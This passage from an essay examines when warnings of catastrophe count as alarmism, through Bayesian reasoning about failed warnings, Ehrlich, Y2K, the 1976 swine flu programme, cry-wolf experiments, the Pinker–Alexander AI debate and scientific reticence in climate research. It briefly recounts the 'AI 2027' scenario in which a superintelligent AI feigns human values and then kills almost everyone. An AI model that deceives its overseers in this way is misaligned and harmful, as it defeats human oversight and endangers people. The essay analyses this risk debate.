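Price's rule seems to justify any demand if the person making it describes a big enough disaster. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture a million people if he refuses. The man doesn't believe it, so the stranger raises the number to a trillion, then higher still. If the threatened loss grows faster than the man's belief in it shrinks, *C* / (*eL*) eventually falls below *p*, and under the formula he should hand over the wallet.

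Price accepts that the objection is reasonable, but replies that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and a mugger has none. He also thinks the objection has little to do with AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts claim are "very far from tiny".

His reply about AI is right for a person who counts only the living, because *L* is then fixed and the threshold cannot shrink to nothing. But the reply depends on whether the claimed probability deserves belief, and a mugger could also claim 10 per cent. Price points out that Boisjoly had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers constantly work with contested expert estimates. That is a good reason not to demand precise statistics before acting, but it does not show whether an expert's 10 per cent is too high. To judge that, people usually look at the record of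 the expert or of others who have issued similar warnings.

### What a failed warning teaches

A warning of catastrophe can be reasonable even if the catastrophe never happens, which weakens the common argument that such warnings have always been wrong. Suppose a hundred people warn of a hundred independent dangers, and the evidence supports a 1 per cent chance of each. About 99 of the warnings will not come true, and there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none will. If each precaution was worth taking against a 1 per cent risk, people should have taken all hundred, and a historian would be wrong to ridicule the 99 warnings later.

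Failed warnings are some evidence about whether warners exaggerate, if they gave probabilities. Suppose a woman often says that some disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening. She may be calibrated, so that about a tenth of these disasters happen, or she may exaggerate, so that only about 1 per cent do. Ten of her warnings fall due and nothing happens. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, if she is calibrated, and 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, if she exaggerates. The result is therefore about 2.6 times as likely if she exaggerates. A listener who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think it 72 per cent likely that she exaggerates, which is a reason for some doubt but far from proof.

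Each further non-event multiplies the odds of exaggeration by 1.1, so after 50 of them the evidence favours exaggeration by about 117 to 1. One disaster would multiply the odds by ten in her favour, enough to cancel about 24 non-events. Confident warnings are much easier to discredit. If someone says "90 per cent" and the alternative hypothesis is that the true chance is 9 per cent, a single non-event favours exaggeration by about 9 to 1.

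The calculation assumes that the warnings are independent and that their dates have passed. Ten failed predictions from one faulty model of the economy should count as closer to one failure than to ten. Hubinger's ten-year forecast about AI, made in 2026, cannot count for or against him until 2036 unless the disaster happens sooner. Someone who says only that AI "could" kill everyone, without a date or a probability, has made a claim that cannot be proved wrong, so it makes their record neither better nor worse.

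Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because anyone able to examine the record will find that humanity survived, whether the past danger was small or large. Philosophers disagree about how far this selection effect reduces the value of the record, but the record is also short. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 45 per cent. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 92 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1. The record is even weaker evidence about new technologies, since 300,000 years of survival without advanced AI do not test whether it is safe. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence, because people survive to record them.

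### Failed and heeded warnings

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, deserves the charge of alarmism. It said that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed millions of people in that decade, far fewer than the book predicted. Ehrlich was right that the world's population would keep growing quickly, but food production grew faster. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because of new high-yield varieties.

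Ehrlich's defenders can't say that his warning prevented the famines, because India had begun importing the new seed before the book came out, and Ehrlich had written that no such effort would be enough. He gave a near-certain forecast with a date, so its failure counts heavily against him. The mistake could also have done serious harm, since he endorsed a proposal to withhold food aid from countries considered beyond saving, including India. Price's rule doesn't help a warner whose precaution would itself kill people, because those deaths count toward *C*.

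The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks and power grids would fail and that nuclear missiles might launch themselves. By a common estimate, organisations spent about $300 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded the threat had been a hoax.

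The Y2K bug was a real fault, not a hoax. Programmers had worked on it for years before the public took notice, and it caused harm in places they had missed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. In cases like this, the best evidence comes from places that ignored the warning. Italy and several other countries prepared late and spent little, yet they also had few problems. They may have benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed elsewhere, but if the most frightening forecasts had been right, they should still have suffered more than they did. The warning that led programmers to fix the bug was sound, but the forecasts of general collapse were not, and by late 1999 governments were fairly confident that no disaster was coming.

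In the swine flu programme of 1976, a reasonable warning became alarmist as it passed from scientists to politicians. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died that February of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the programme for the government, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent. The health secretary then told the White House budget office that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never spread beyond the base. Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 45 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to cause a paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in roughly one recipient in 100,000.

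A 2 per cent chance of a million deaths is an average of 20,000 deaths, which easily justified making a vaccine but did not clearly justify injecting everyone at once. One of the government's advisers had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else, which would have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. The formula above compares a precaution only with doing nothing, so it can make an expensive plan look good when a cheaper one would be better. The experts' estimates had been fair, but saying that the virus "will kill" presented a small chance as a certainty.

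People don't always criticize precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes a 1976 evacuation around a Caribbean volcano, which observers later judged justified although the feared eruption did not follow. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of officials who failed to warn people before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019.

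### Do false alarms stop people listening?

Even a justified warning may do harm if it makes people ignore the next one. In Carnation, Washington, an evacuation alarm went off by mistake several times. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else there. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the cry wolf effect in a laboratory. Students imagined they were looking after a town's roads over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a night when the temperature fell below freezing cost $5,000. To minimise expected costs, a player should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 1,000 / 5,000, or 20 per cent. A computer aid advised most players when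 to salt, using a different threshold for each group, so some groups had more false alarms than others. Some players also saw the probability of freezing. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for the 354 students in the final analysis. A compliance score of 1 means that players agreed with the advice no more often than players who never received it.

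| Aid advised salting when chance of freezing reached | False alarms | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The best possible advice, which used the 20 per cent threshold, was a false alarm 64 per cent of the time. Players complied less when the rate rose to 68 per cent, but cutting it from 64 to 60 per cent made no significant difference. Compliance also fell when the rate was cut to 53 per cent, perhaps because the aid then missed many freezing nights. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn's conclusion that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. Telling players the probability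 of freezing helped them more than reducing false alarms did.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) ran a game of 100 rounds in which players could pay to avoid a possible loss. Players were given the probability of the loss, a recommendation about what to do, or both. Recommendations alone lost their influence more easily after false alarms, which Bolton and Katok attributed to the false certainty of such advice. Players who saw probabilities were more likely to abandon their usual choice when the forecast called for it, and giving both kept most of the advantages of each.

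These results favour warners who say "10 per cent" over those who say "we are all going to die". But in an earlier version of the salting game, with a threshold of about 17 per cent, LeClerc found that when the chance of freezing was only slightly above the threshold, players who were shown that chance salted less often than players who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently took a low number as permission to do nothing. An honest estimate of a 10 per cent risk of extinction could have the same effect on some people, and this may be what tempts warners to exaggerate.

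Evidence from real storms is mixed. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-east of the country and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. Around 30 per cent lived in counties where no warning in five years had been followed by an observed tornado. The actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter, and most people thought the warnings more accurate than they were. However, the paper also cites a 2009 analysis by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Casualties are better evidence than people's own reports of what they did, so it would be rash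 to conclude that false alarms do no harm.

None of this applies directly to warnings of extinction. Tornado warnings come every year, and people soon find out whether they were right. A warning that AI may kill everyone within ten years offers no such feedback, so people are likely to judge it by the smaller predictions of those who made it.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate about whether forecasts of AI doom are reasonable. Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had expressed scepticism about such forecasts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs, but he stood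 by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for making paperclips.

Some of the quarrel was about manners. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are male or lead unconventional lives. Pinker replied that he had criticised ideas, not people.

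Pinker's first substantive argument is that the forecasts mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs only the commonsense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good argument that progress will stop just short of human ability. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, much as mental abilities correlate in people and in some animals.

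Alexander then examines Pinker's own forecasts. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed at simple sums about trophies on a table, Alexander predicted that larger models would get them right, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do such sums. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Sceptics rarely have to answer for failed forecasts as alarmists do, and Alexander is right to hold Pinker to his. These forecasts are strong evidence that Pinker underestimated how fast AI would improve.

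They are much weaker evidence about extinction. A machine could be far better than people at mathematics without wanting to harm them or being able to. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so the success with Navier–Stokes does not weaken Pinker's point about observation and experiment. A machine that wanted to design a new weapon would presumably have to test it, which would take time and might reveal what it was doing. Pinker's case also concerns motive and means. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) introduces an interview with Pinker by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, reports Pinker's argument that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, and Alexander's answer that people will hand over control themselves.

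They also disagree about the numbers. Pinker, as Robbins quotes him, calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. The survey shows that Alexander's worry is common among people who know the technology, but not that their estimates are calibrated, since none of them has a record of forecasting extinctions. A sceptic's estimate of nearly zero is no better founded, and only a very low estimate would justify inaction. A person who thinks the true figure is 1 per cent can fairly call "one in three" an exaggeration, but should still support the $1 trillion research programme in the example above. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander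 agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

On 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and the other members of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI pretends to share human values, cures most diseases, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that 2027 was about six weeks away and that the group had called it their "modal (most likely) year", but he acknowledged that their median dates were "somewhat longer".

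The most likely single year for an event can be much earlier than the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80 per cent chance that 2027 will pass without the event. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI overtakes its makers in 2027, but the killing comes in mid-2030, as the passage that Pinker quotes makes clear. The scenario would therefore not be refuted if people were still alive on 1 January 2028.

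AI 2027 has its authors' most likely year in its title, where many readers will take it for a deadline, and the authors bear some of the blame for that misreading. The charge of alarmism therefore has some force as a complaint about presentation, but whether the forecast itself was too early depends on what happens. If 2027 ends without AI that outperforms its makers, that result will favour a sceptic who gave that year 1 per cent over a hypothetical forecaster who gave it 20 per cent, but only by odds of about 1.2 to 1.

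## Does fear of the label make experts understate risks?

A scientist who expects to be called alarmist may describe a danger more mildly than the evidence, or their private judgement, supports. James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, called this tendency reticence in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007).

Hansen encountered experts' reluctance to speak publicly when he testified in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He could not do so on the spot, although his conversations and emails with the relevant scientists had given him the impression that they were deeply worried.

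The lawyer's question was effective, but silence is weak evidence of disagreement. Suppose there are 100 glaciologists, and each one who agrees with Hansen has a 2 per cent chance of saying so in public. If 60 of them agree, there is a 30 per cent chance that none has spoken (0.98 to the power of 60). If only 10 agree, the chance is 82 per cent. Silence from all of them therefore favours the lower number by less than 3 to 1. The evidence is weaker still because scientists take cues from each other, so one person's silence encourages another's.

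Hansen blamed what he called the John Mercer effect. In 1978 Mercer had suggested that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that scientists who called the paper alarmist gained authority, and he believed that they also got research money more easily. The US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his work after his 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels. He also recalled a late-1980s conference where participants told a journalist that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

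Nobody held the ballot, and Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove that reticence about ice sheets existed. Some glaciologists who declined to endorse a rise of 5 metres in 2007 may simply have thought he was wrong. He had reached that figure in an example of how fast the sea might rise, which assumed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount added would double every decade. The total would reach about 5 metres by 2095, with half of it added in the last ten years. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected a likely rise of 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under its highest-emissions scenario, though it could not rule out almost 2 metres.

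### Erring on the side of least drama

One way to look for reticence is to check whether experts' past predictions were too mild. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) gathered earlier comparisons between predictions, mostly from IPCC reports, and observations. In their main cases, some predictions were too mild and others too severe.

| Prediction | What happened | Danger overstated or understated? |
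|---|---|---|
| Warming, 1990 report | Slower than predicted | Overstated |
| Sea level, 1990 report | Rose less than the median prediction | Overstated |
| Arctic ozone hole in spring 1992 (NASA) | No hole formed that year | Overstated |
| Warming, 2001 report | 0.33 °C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | Neither |
| Sea level, 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Understated |
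| Summer sea ice in the Arctic, models used for the 2007 report | Fell below the worst case in 2007 | Understated |

Brysse and colleagues also note that IPCC projections had left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. Because understatement was the more common mistake after 1990, they conclude that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

The sample is small, however, and its cases overlap. An unbiased forecaster would make four independent mistakes in the same direction about one time in eight. Faster melting of ice sheets and faster warming of the oceans both raise the sea, so counting them along with sea level partly counts the same mistake twice. The IPCC's projections also look better over a longer period. Torbjörn Törnqvist, the lead author of a 2025 comparison, was amazed at how good the projections of the mid-1990s had been, according to Tulane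 University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The IPCC's best estimate in 1996 was a rise of 8 centimetres, and satellites have since measured 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. The projection for melting ice sheets was 2 centimetres too low, so the projections for the other causes must have been about 1 centimetre too high in total. That supports Hansen's complaint about ice sheets but not a general tendency to understate. Researchers still warn that projections may be too low because ice-sheet models leave out some processes (ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises one such paper).

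The IPCC's 2007 report shows how experts can understate a danger without lying. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than the models had simulated. The IPCC's authors considered using rougher methods, or calling their figures a probable lower bound. In the end they did not forecast changes in ice flow, and published a range of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100, with a caveat. One of them, Richard Alley, said they had "dug our heels in" because they did not know enough to give an answer. Hansen points out that many journalists then reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast. Declining to guess is respectable scientific practice, but many readers took 59 centimetres for the worst case.

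Brysse and colleagues consider fear of attack as one possible cause of understatement. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole formed, and *The Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses were worse than those the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought industry's attacks on Ben Santer, lead author of a chapter in the 1995 report, had made later authors more careful.

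Brysse and colleagues give more weight to scientists' own values, though. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and conventional statistics treats a false alarm as a worse error than a missed effect. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the 1980s, when many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had any stake in the answer. One palaeontologist, Dale Russell, wrote that his colleagues favoured whichever hypothesis caused "minimum astonishment". If Brysse and colleagues are right, scientists would understate dramatic dangers even if nobody had ever called them alarmists, and the label only strengthens that tendency.

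Climate scientists also have reasons to exaggerate. Their critics like to quote Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who wrote that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios" to get media coverage. He was describing a conflict between being effective and being honest, and added that he hoped scientists could be both. The philosopher Anna Leuschner describes a similar bind in *The Dilemma of Climate Change Communication*, in which people ignore cautious scientists' results and call outspoken scientists hysterical.

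### Seepage

Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015), in *Seepage*, argue that contrarian claims affect climate scientists even while the scientists are busy refuting them. They propose three psychological mechanisms:

- Stereotype threat is the response people have when someone reminds them of an unflattering stereotype about their group. A scientist who keeps hearing that climate scientists are alarmists may play down a risk to avoid fitting the description.
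- Pluralistic ignorance can arise when a minority gets a disproportionate share of public attention. Scientists who think the IPCC's forecasts are about right, or too mild, may keep hearing that it exaggerates, wrongly conclude that few colleagues agree with them, and stay quiet.
- The third-person effect is the common belief that persuasion works on other people but not on oneself. A scientist who is sure that a false argument has had no influence on him or her has no reason to guard against it.

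Psychologists had documented all three in other settings. Lewandowsky and his co-authors used the "pause" in global warming to show them occurring in climate science. Average surface temperatures rose more slowly than usual for about a decade after 1998, a very hot year, and from 2006 contrarians claimed that warming had stopped. Scientists eventually published more than 200 papers on the subject, many of which called it a pause or a "hiatus".

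*Seepage*, Lewandowsky's summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives two criteria for detecting the influence. Scientists must have adopted language or assumptions from outside their field or from a few dissenters, and in doing so departed from their earlier practice without good reason. He thinks the treatment of the "pause" in global warming meets both. Climatologists had always known that temperatures fluctuate from decade to decade, and had made no special effort to explain the unusually fast warming in the 15 years up to 2007. Yet when warming slowed for a short time, some papers described the slowdown as a challenge to the prevailing view.

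Richard Betts of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, objected that scientists had good reasons to study the slowdown. He said that governments wanted forecasts for the next decade to help them adapt, and that the fast warming after 1992 had been easy to explain because the cooling from the Pinatubo eruption was wearing off. Lewandowsky, in *Voices from the climate community on “seepage”*, answered that Pinatubo could not account for all the 15-year periods that the paper covered. But an observation that seems to disagree with a forecast normally attracts research, whether or not contrarians have noticed it. And by Lewandowsky's own account, all the papers on the pause confirmed that greenhouse warming was continuing. The case may show that contrarians influenced what scientists studied and what they called it, but it does not show that scientists understated the risk.

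Lewandowsky's post also quotes Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist in Texas, who suspected that attacks on his public statements made him "water down" what he said. His remark bears more directly on the question than the pause does, though he was guessing about his own motives.

### A simulation of the stubborn minority

Four years later Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, tested the idea in a computer model. It contains 1,000 agents, most of them scientists and the rest contrarians, who all begin in 1950 by giving climate change a probability of 1 per cent. Every year each agent looks up the latest global temperature and calculates the trend over the years it remembers, usually 15 for a scientist and 3 for a contrarian. It then turns the trend into a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports warming:

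LR = 10^(*β* − *S*)

Here *β* is the trend and *S* is the agent's bias, which is zero for scientists and 0.015 for contrarians. The agent multiplies its odds by this ratio. Five times a year it also receives a trend from another agent and updates its odds the same way.

If the trend is 0.02 degrees a year, each update multiplies a scientist's odds by about 1.05, so a scientist who starts at 1 to 99 reaches even odds after about 100 updates, or 17 years. A contrarian's odds grow by a factor of only 1.01 each time, so reaching even odds takes 67 years. If the trend is 0.015 degrees a year or less, the contrarian never becomes more convinced.

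Without contrarians, the simulated scientists were almost certain of warming by about 2000, even if they remembered only three years. Contrarians without a bias also became convinced, so looking at short periods was not enough to sustain denial. Lewandowsky and colleagues then made 3, 10 or 20 per cent of the agents biased contrarians and varied the share of messages they sent, up to half. The scientists always reached a consensus eventually, but in eight of the nine combinations they took longer than they would have without contrarians. The exception was the combination closest to the actual make-up of climate science, in which contrarians were 3 per cent of the agents and sent 3 per cent of the messages. During the years of the pause, contrarians had a clear effect only when they sent at least 20 per cent of the messages.

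The last experiment added 1,000 simulated members of the public, who saw no data and heard only other agents' interpretations. They came to agree with the scientists if contrarians spoke in proportion to their numbers, but stayed unsure if they heard from both sides equally often. The real American public believed in climate change far earlier than the simulated public did, and its level of belief was about the same 20 years ago as it is now.

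The model makes it plausible that a loud minority can slow down an honest community. But it doesn't model reticence, because none of its agents has a reputation to lose or says anything milder than it believes. The scientists fall behind because they accept poor evidence from contrarians. They also treat every message as fresh evidence, although all the messages come from the same thermometers.

### Fear or ordinary caution?

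Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as head of his NASA institute, doubts that there is a general bias. Writing on the blog RealClimate, he called the examples that Hansen and Brysse and colleagues offer "weak tea". In his view they show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe, and that scientists should say when a forecast depends on the weather. He wrote that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions. Some had forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and others had predicted global cooling in 2008. Schmidt had criticised the sea-ice forecasts for having no basis in physics, not for being frightening. He also noted that the theory of reticence is hard to refute, since reticent scientists will not admit to it.

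A commenter named Stefan, who wrote as a fellow climate scientist, replied that the people making dramatic predictions were exceptions. He argued that colleagues ridicule scientists who make bold claims, and that a report needing consensus drifts towards whatever everyone can accept. Schmidt also considered whether scientists hide the worst cases because they think hope persuades people better than fear, but he found little evidence of that either.

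Fear of the label and ordinary caution should affect what scientists say in different ways. A scientist who is merely cautious should give the same answer anonymously as under their own name, whereas one who fears the label should give a graver answer in private. Shanklin's remark suggests such a gap, but it is one person's impression of his colleagues. Ordinary caution should also make scientists as slow to accept surprisingly good news as surprisingly bad news. Scientists who fear the label should soften their statements after being publicly attacked, and by more than similar scientists who were not attacked.

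The evidence is thin and mixed. NASA changed its behaviour after 1992, but its forecast had just proved wrong, and wrong forecasts make people careful even when no newspaper mocks them. By 2005 Schmidt and others were again making dramatic predictions about Arctic ozone, and these proved accurate. In interviews cited by Lewandowsky and colleagues, every scientist who had received a legal demand for emails had changed how they communicated, and many censored themselves. That shows fear of having private remarks quoted, which is not quite the same as understating a risk in print.

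A survey of 123 German climate scientists offers evidence against the idea that fear of seeming alarmist makes experts understate risks. It asked how willing they would be to publish an invented finding, which implied either fast or slow climate change. Their worries that the public would misread the result, or that interest groups would exploit it, weighed more heavily when it implied slow change. These scientists apparently feared helping contrarians more than they feared sounding alarmist. Their answers may not show how they would treat a real finding that could affect their careers, but the survey at least compared responses to both kinds of result, which anecdotes about scientists' reticence do not.

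### Is extreme warming under-studied?

Experts can also understate a danger by not studying it. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that this has happened with warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, which they call extreme. They cite two analyses of the text of IPCC reports. One found that such temperatures get less coverage than their likelihood warrants, and the other found that coverage has shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. They blame this partly on scientists' wish not to be alarmist, but also on the Paris Agreement, whose targets of 1.5 and 2 °C naturally attracted research, and on the difficulty of working out how a failed harvest might lead to a war.

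Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that catastrophe already gets too much attention in climate science. Scenarios with very high emissions, such as RCP8.5, account for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts, though many experts now consider them implausible. Burgess and colleagues also warn that apocalyptic forecasts can do harm. They write that inaccurate predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about China's one-child policy and forced sterilisation in several countries.

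Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, argue that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A scenario specifies only carbon emissions, but disaster also depends on how the climate responds, how severe the impacts are, how fragile societies are and how people react. They calculate that even if each of these five stages had a 99 per cent chance of going well, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere along the chain would be 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). The 99 per cent is an assumption, however, and at 99.9 per cent the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5 per cent.

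The two groups are mostly counting different things. A study can use a very high emissions scenario to estimate crop yields in 2080 without examining whether governments would collapse. So scientists may well both overuse extreme emissions scenarios and neglect extreme consequences. The neglect is poor evidence of fear, because the Paris targets and the difficulty of the subject could explain it. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, accept that research on extreme consequences is needed but worry that it could make people feel hopeless.

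### The reputation trap

Fear for their reputations can also keep scientists away from a subject altogether, as in the reputation trap that Price illustrates with cold fusion. He has followed that field since 2011 and treats reactions to his own articles about it as part of his evidence. The trap sustains itself because able scientists avoid the subject, weaker ones do most of the work, and the quality of that work then seems to justify avoiding it.

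A secret ballot would not detect a reputation trap, because scientists can sincerely dismiss a subject they have never looked at. The remedy is for someone with a secure reputation to investigate. Google paid about 30 researchers to look for cold fusion, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of it. Price's example is therefore better evidence for his account of how scientists behave than for cold fusion itself. The investigation was still worthwhile, because a careful negative result is much more informative than a dismissal without investigation.

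The study of extinction risk from AI was probably in a mild reputation trap until about 2015. Philosophers and independent writers did much of the early work, which gave engineers a reason to ignore it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts about the risk, in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to anything philosophical. Such material was scarce while machine-learning researchers avoided the subject. The field was largely out of the trap by 2026, because Hinton and Bengio had taken up the question and the leading companies employed teams to work on it.

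### What AI researchers say in public and in private

The same 2025 paper surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. A reputation trap would produce this pattern if the subject's bad name kept experts from reading arguments that would have worried them. But the pattern would also appear if experts who were already worried were more likely to read about AI safety. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the arguments to randomly chosen experts and see whether their views changed.

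Some people who warn about AI accuse their colleagues of reticence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments in debates about AI risk, found six speakers who argued that complacency and denial were delaying safety work. They argued in part that researchers and institutions censor themselves or look away because the risks are unsettling. This is one side's accusation rather than a measurement, and the motive it describes is dread of the danger itself, which would exist even without the label "doomer".

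Pluralistic ignorance is easier to measure. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, for their views on disputed questions and for their guesses about their colleagues' views. A large majority wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring disciplines, but they greatly underestimated how many others agreed. Researchers aren't called alarmist for holding that view, so they can misjudge each other badly without any intimidation. If they also underestimated how many colleagues shared their views on extinction, that would not by itself show that fear of the label was the cause.

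First-hand statements suggest that concern about employers has restrained experts at least as much as fear of being called alarmist. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Coxon, senior people spoke more mildly in public than in private. They may have feared ridicule, but they may also have been thinking of customers, regulators or the risk of a panic. But Hubinger published his estimate of more than 10 per cent while leading a team at Anthropic, so the penalty for candour there cannot have been prohibitive by then.

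In groups devoted to preventing extinction, experts may instead feel pressure to overstate risks. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, later the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, published a paper criticising the methods of existential-risk research. Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether funders would punish them. This is only one case, and the dispute was about criticism of the field's methods rather than a low estimate of the risk. The high estimates common in such groups are not evidence of pressure either, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom take jobs preventing it.

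If engineers at ordinary AI companies and members of safety groups both conform to the views of those around them, the engineers would give higher estimates of extinction risk in anonymous surveys than they do in public, and the safety group members would give lower ones. Experts would then disagree about extinction less than they appear to in public.

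## Does an extreme proposal make a moderate one look central?

An expert who wants to avoid the charge of alarmism might welcome a more extreme proposal from a colleague. A professor who wants the government to license advanced AI could seem moderate next to a campaigner who demands a worldwide ban on it, which would be a contrast effect. But there might also be an assimilation effect, in which listeners group the two together as people who want to stop AI and see the professor as more extreme than before.

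### When to expect contrast

The social psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland produced both effects in the 1950s. In one experiment, people lifted weights of 55 to 141 grams and sorted them into six classes from light to heavy. When people also lifted a comparison weight about as heavy as the heaviest in the set, the other weights seemed heavier (assimilation). When the comparison weight was far heavier, up to 347 grams, the others seemed lighter (contrast).

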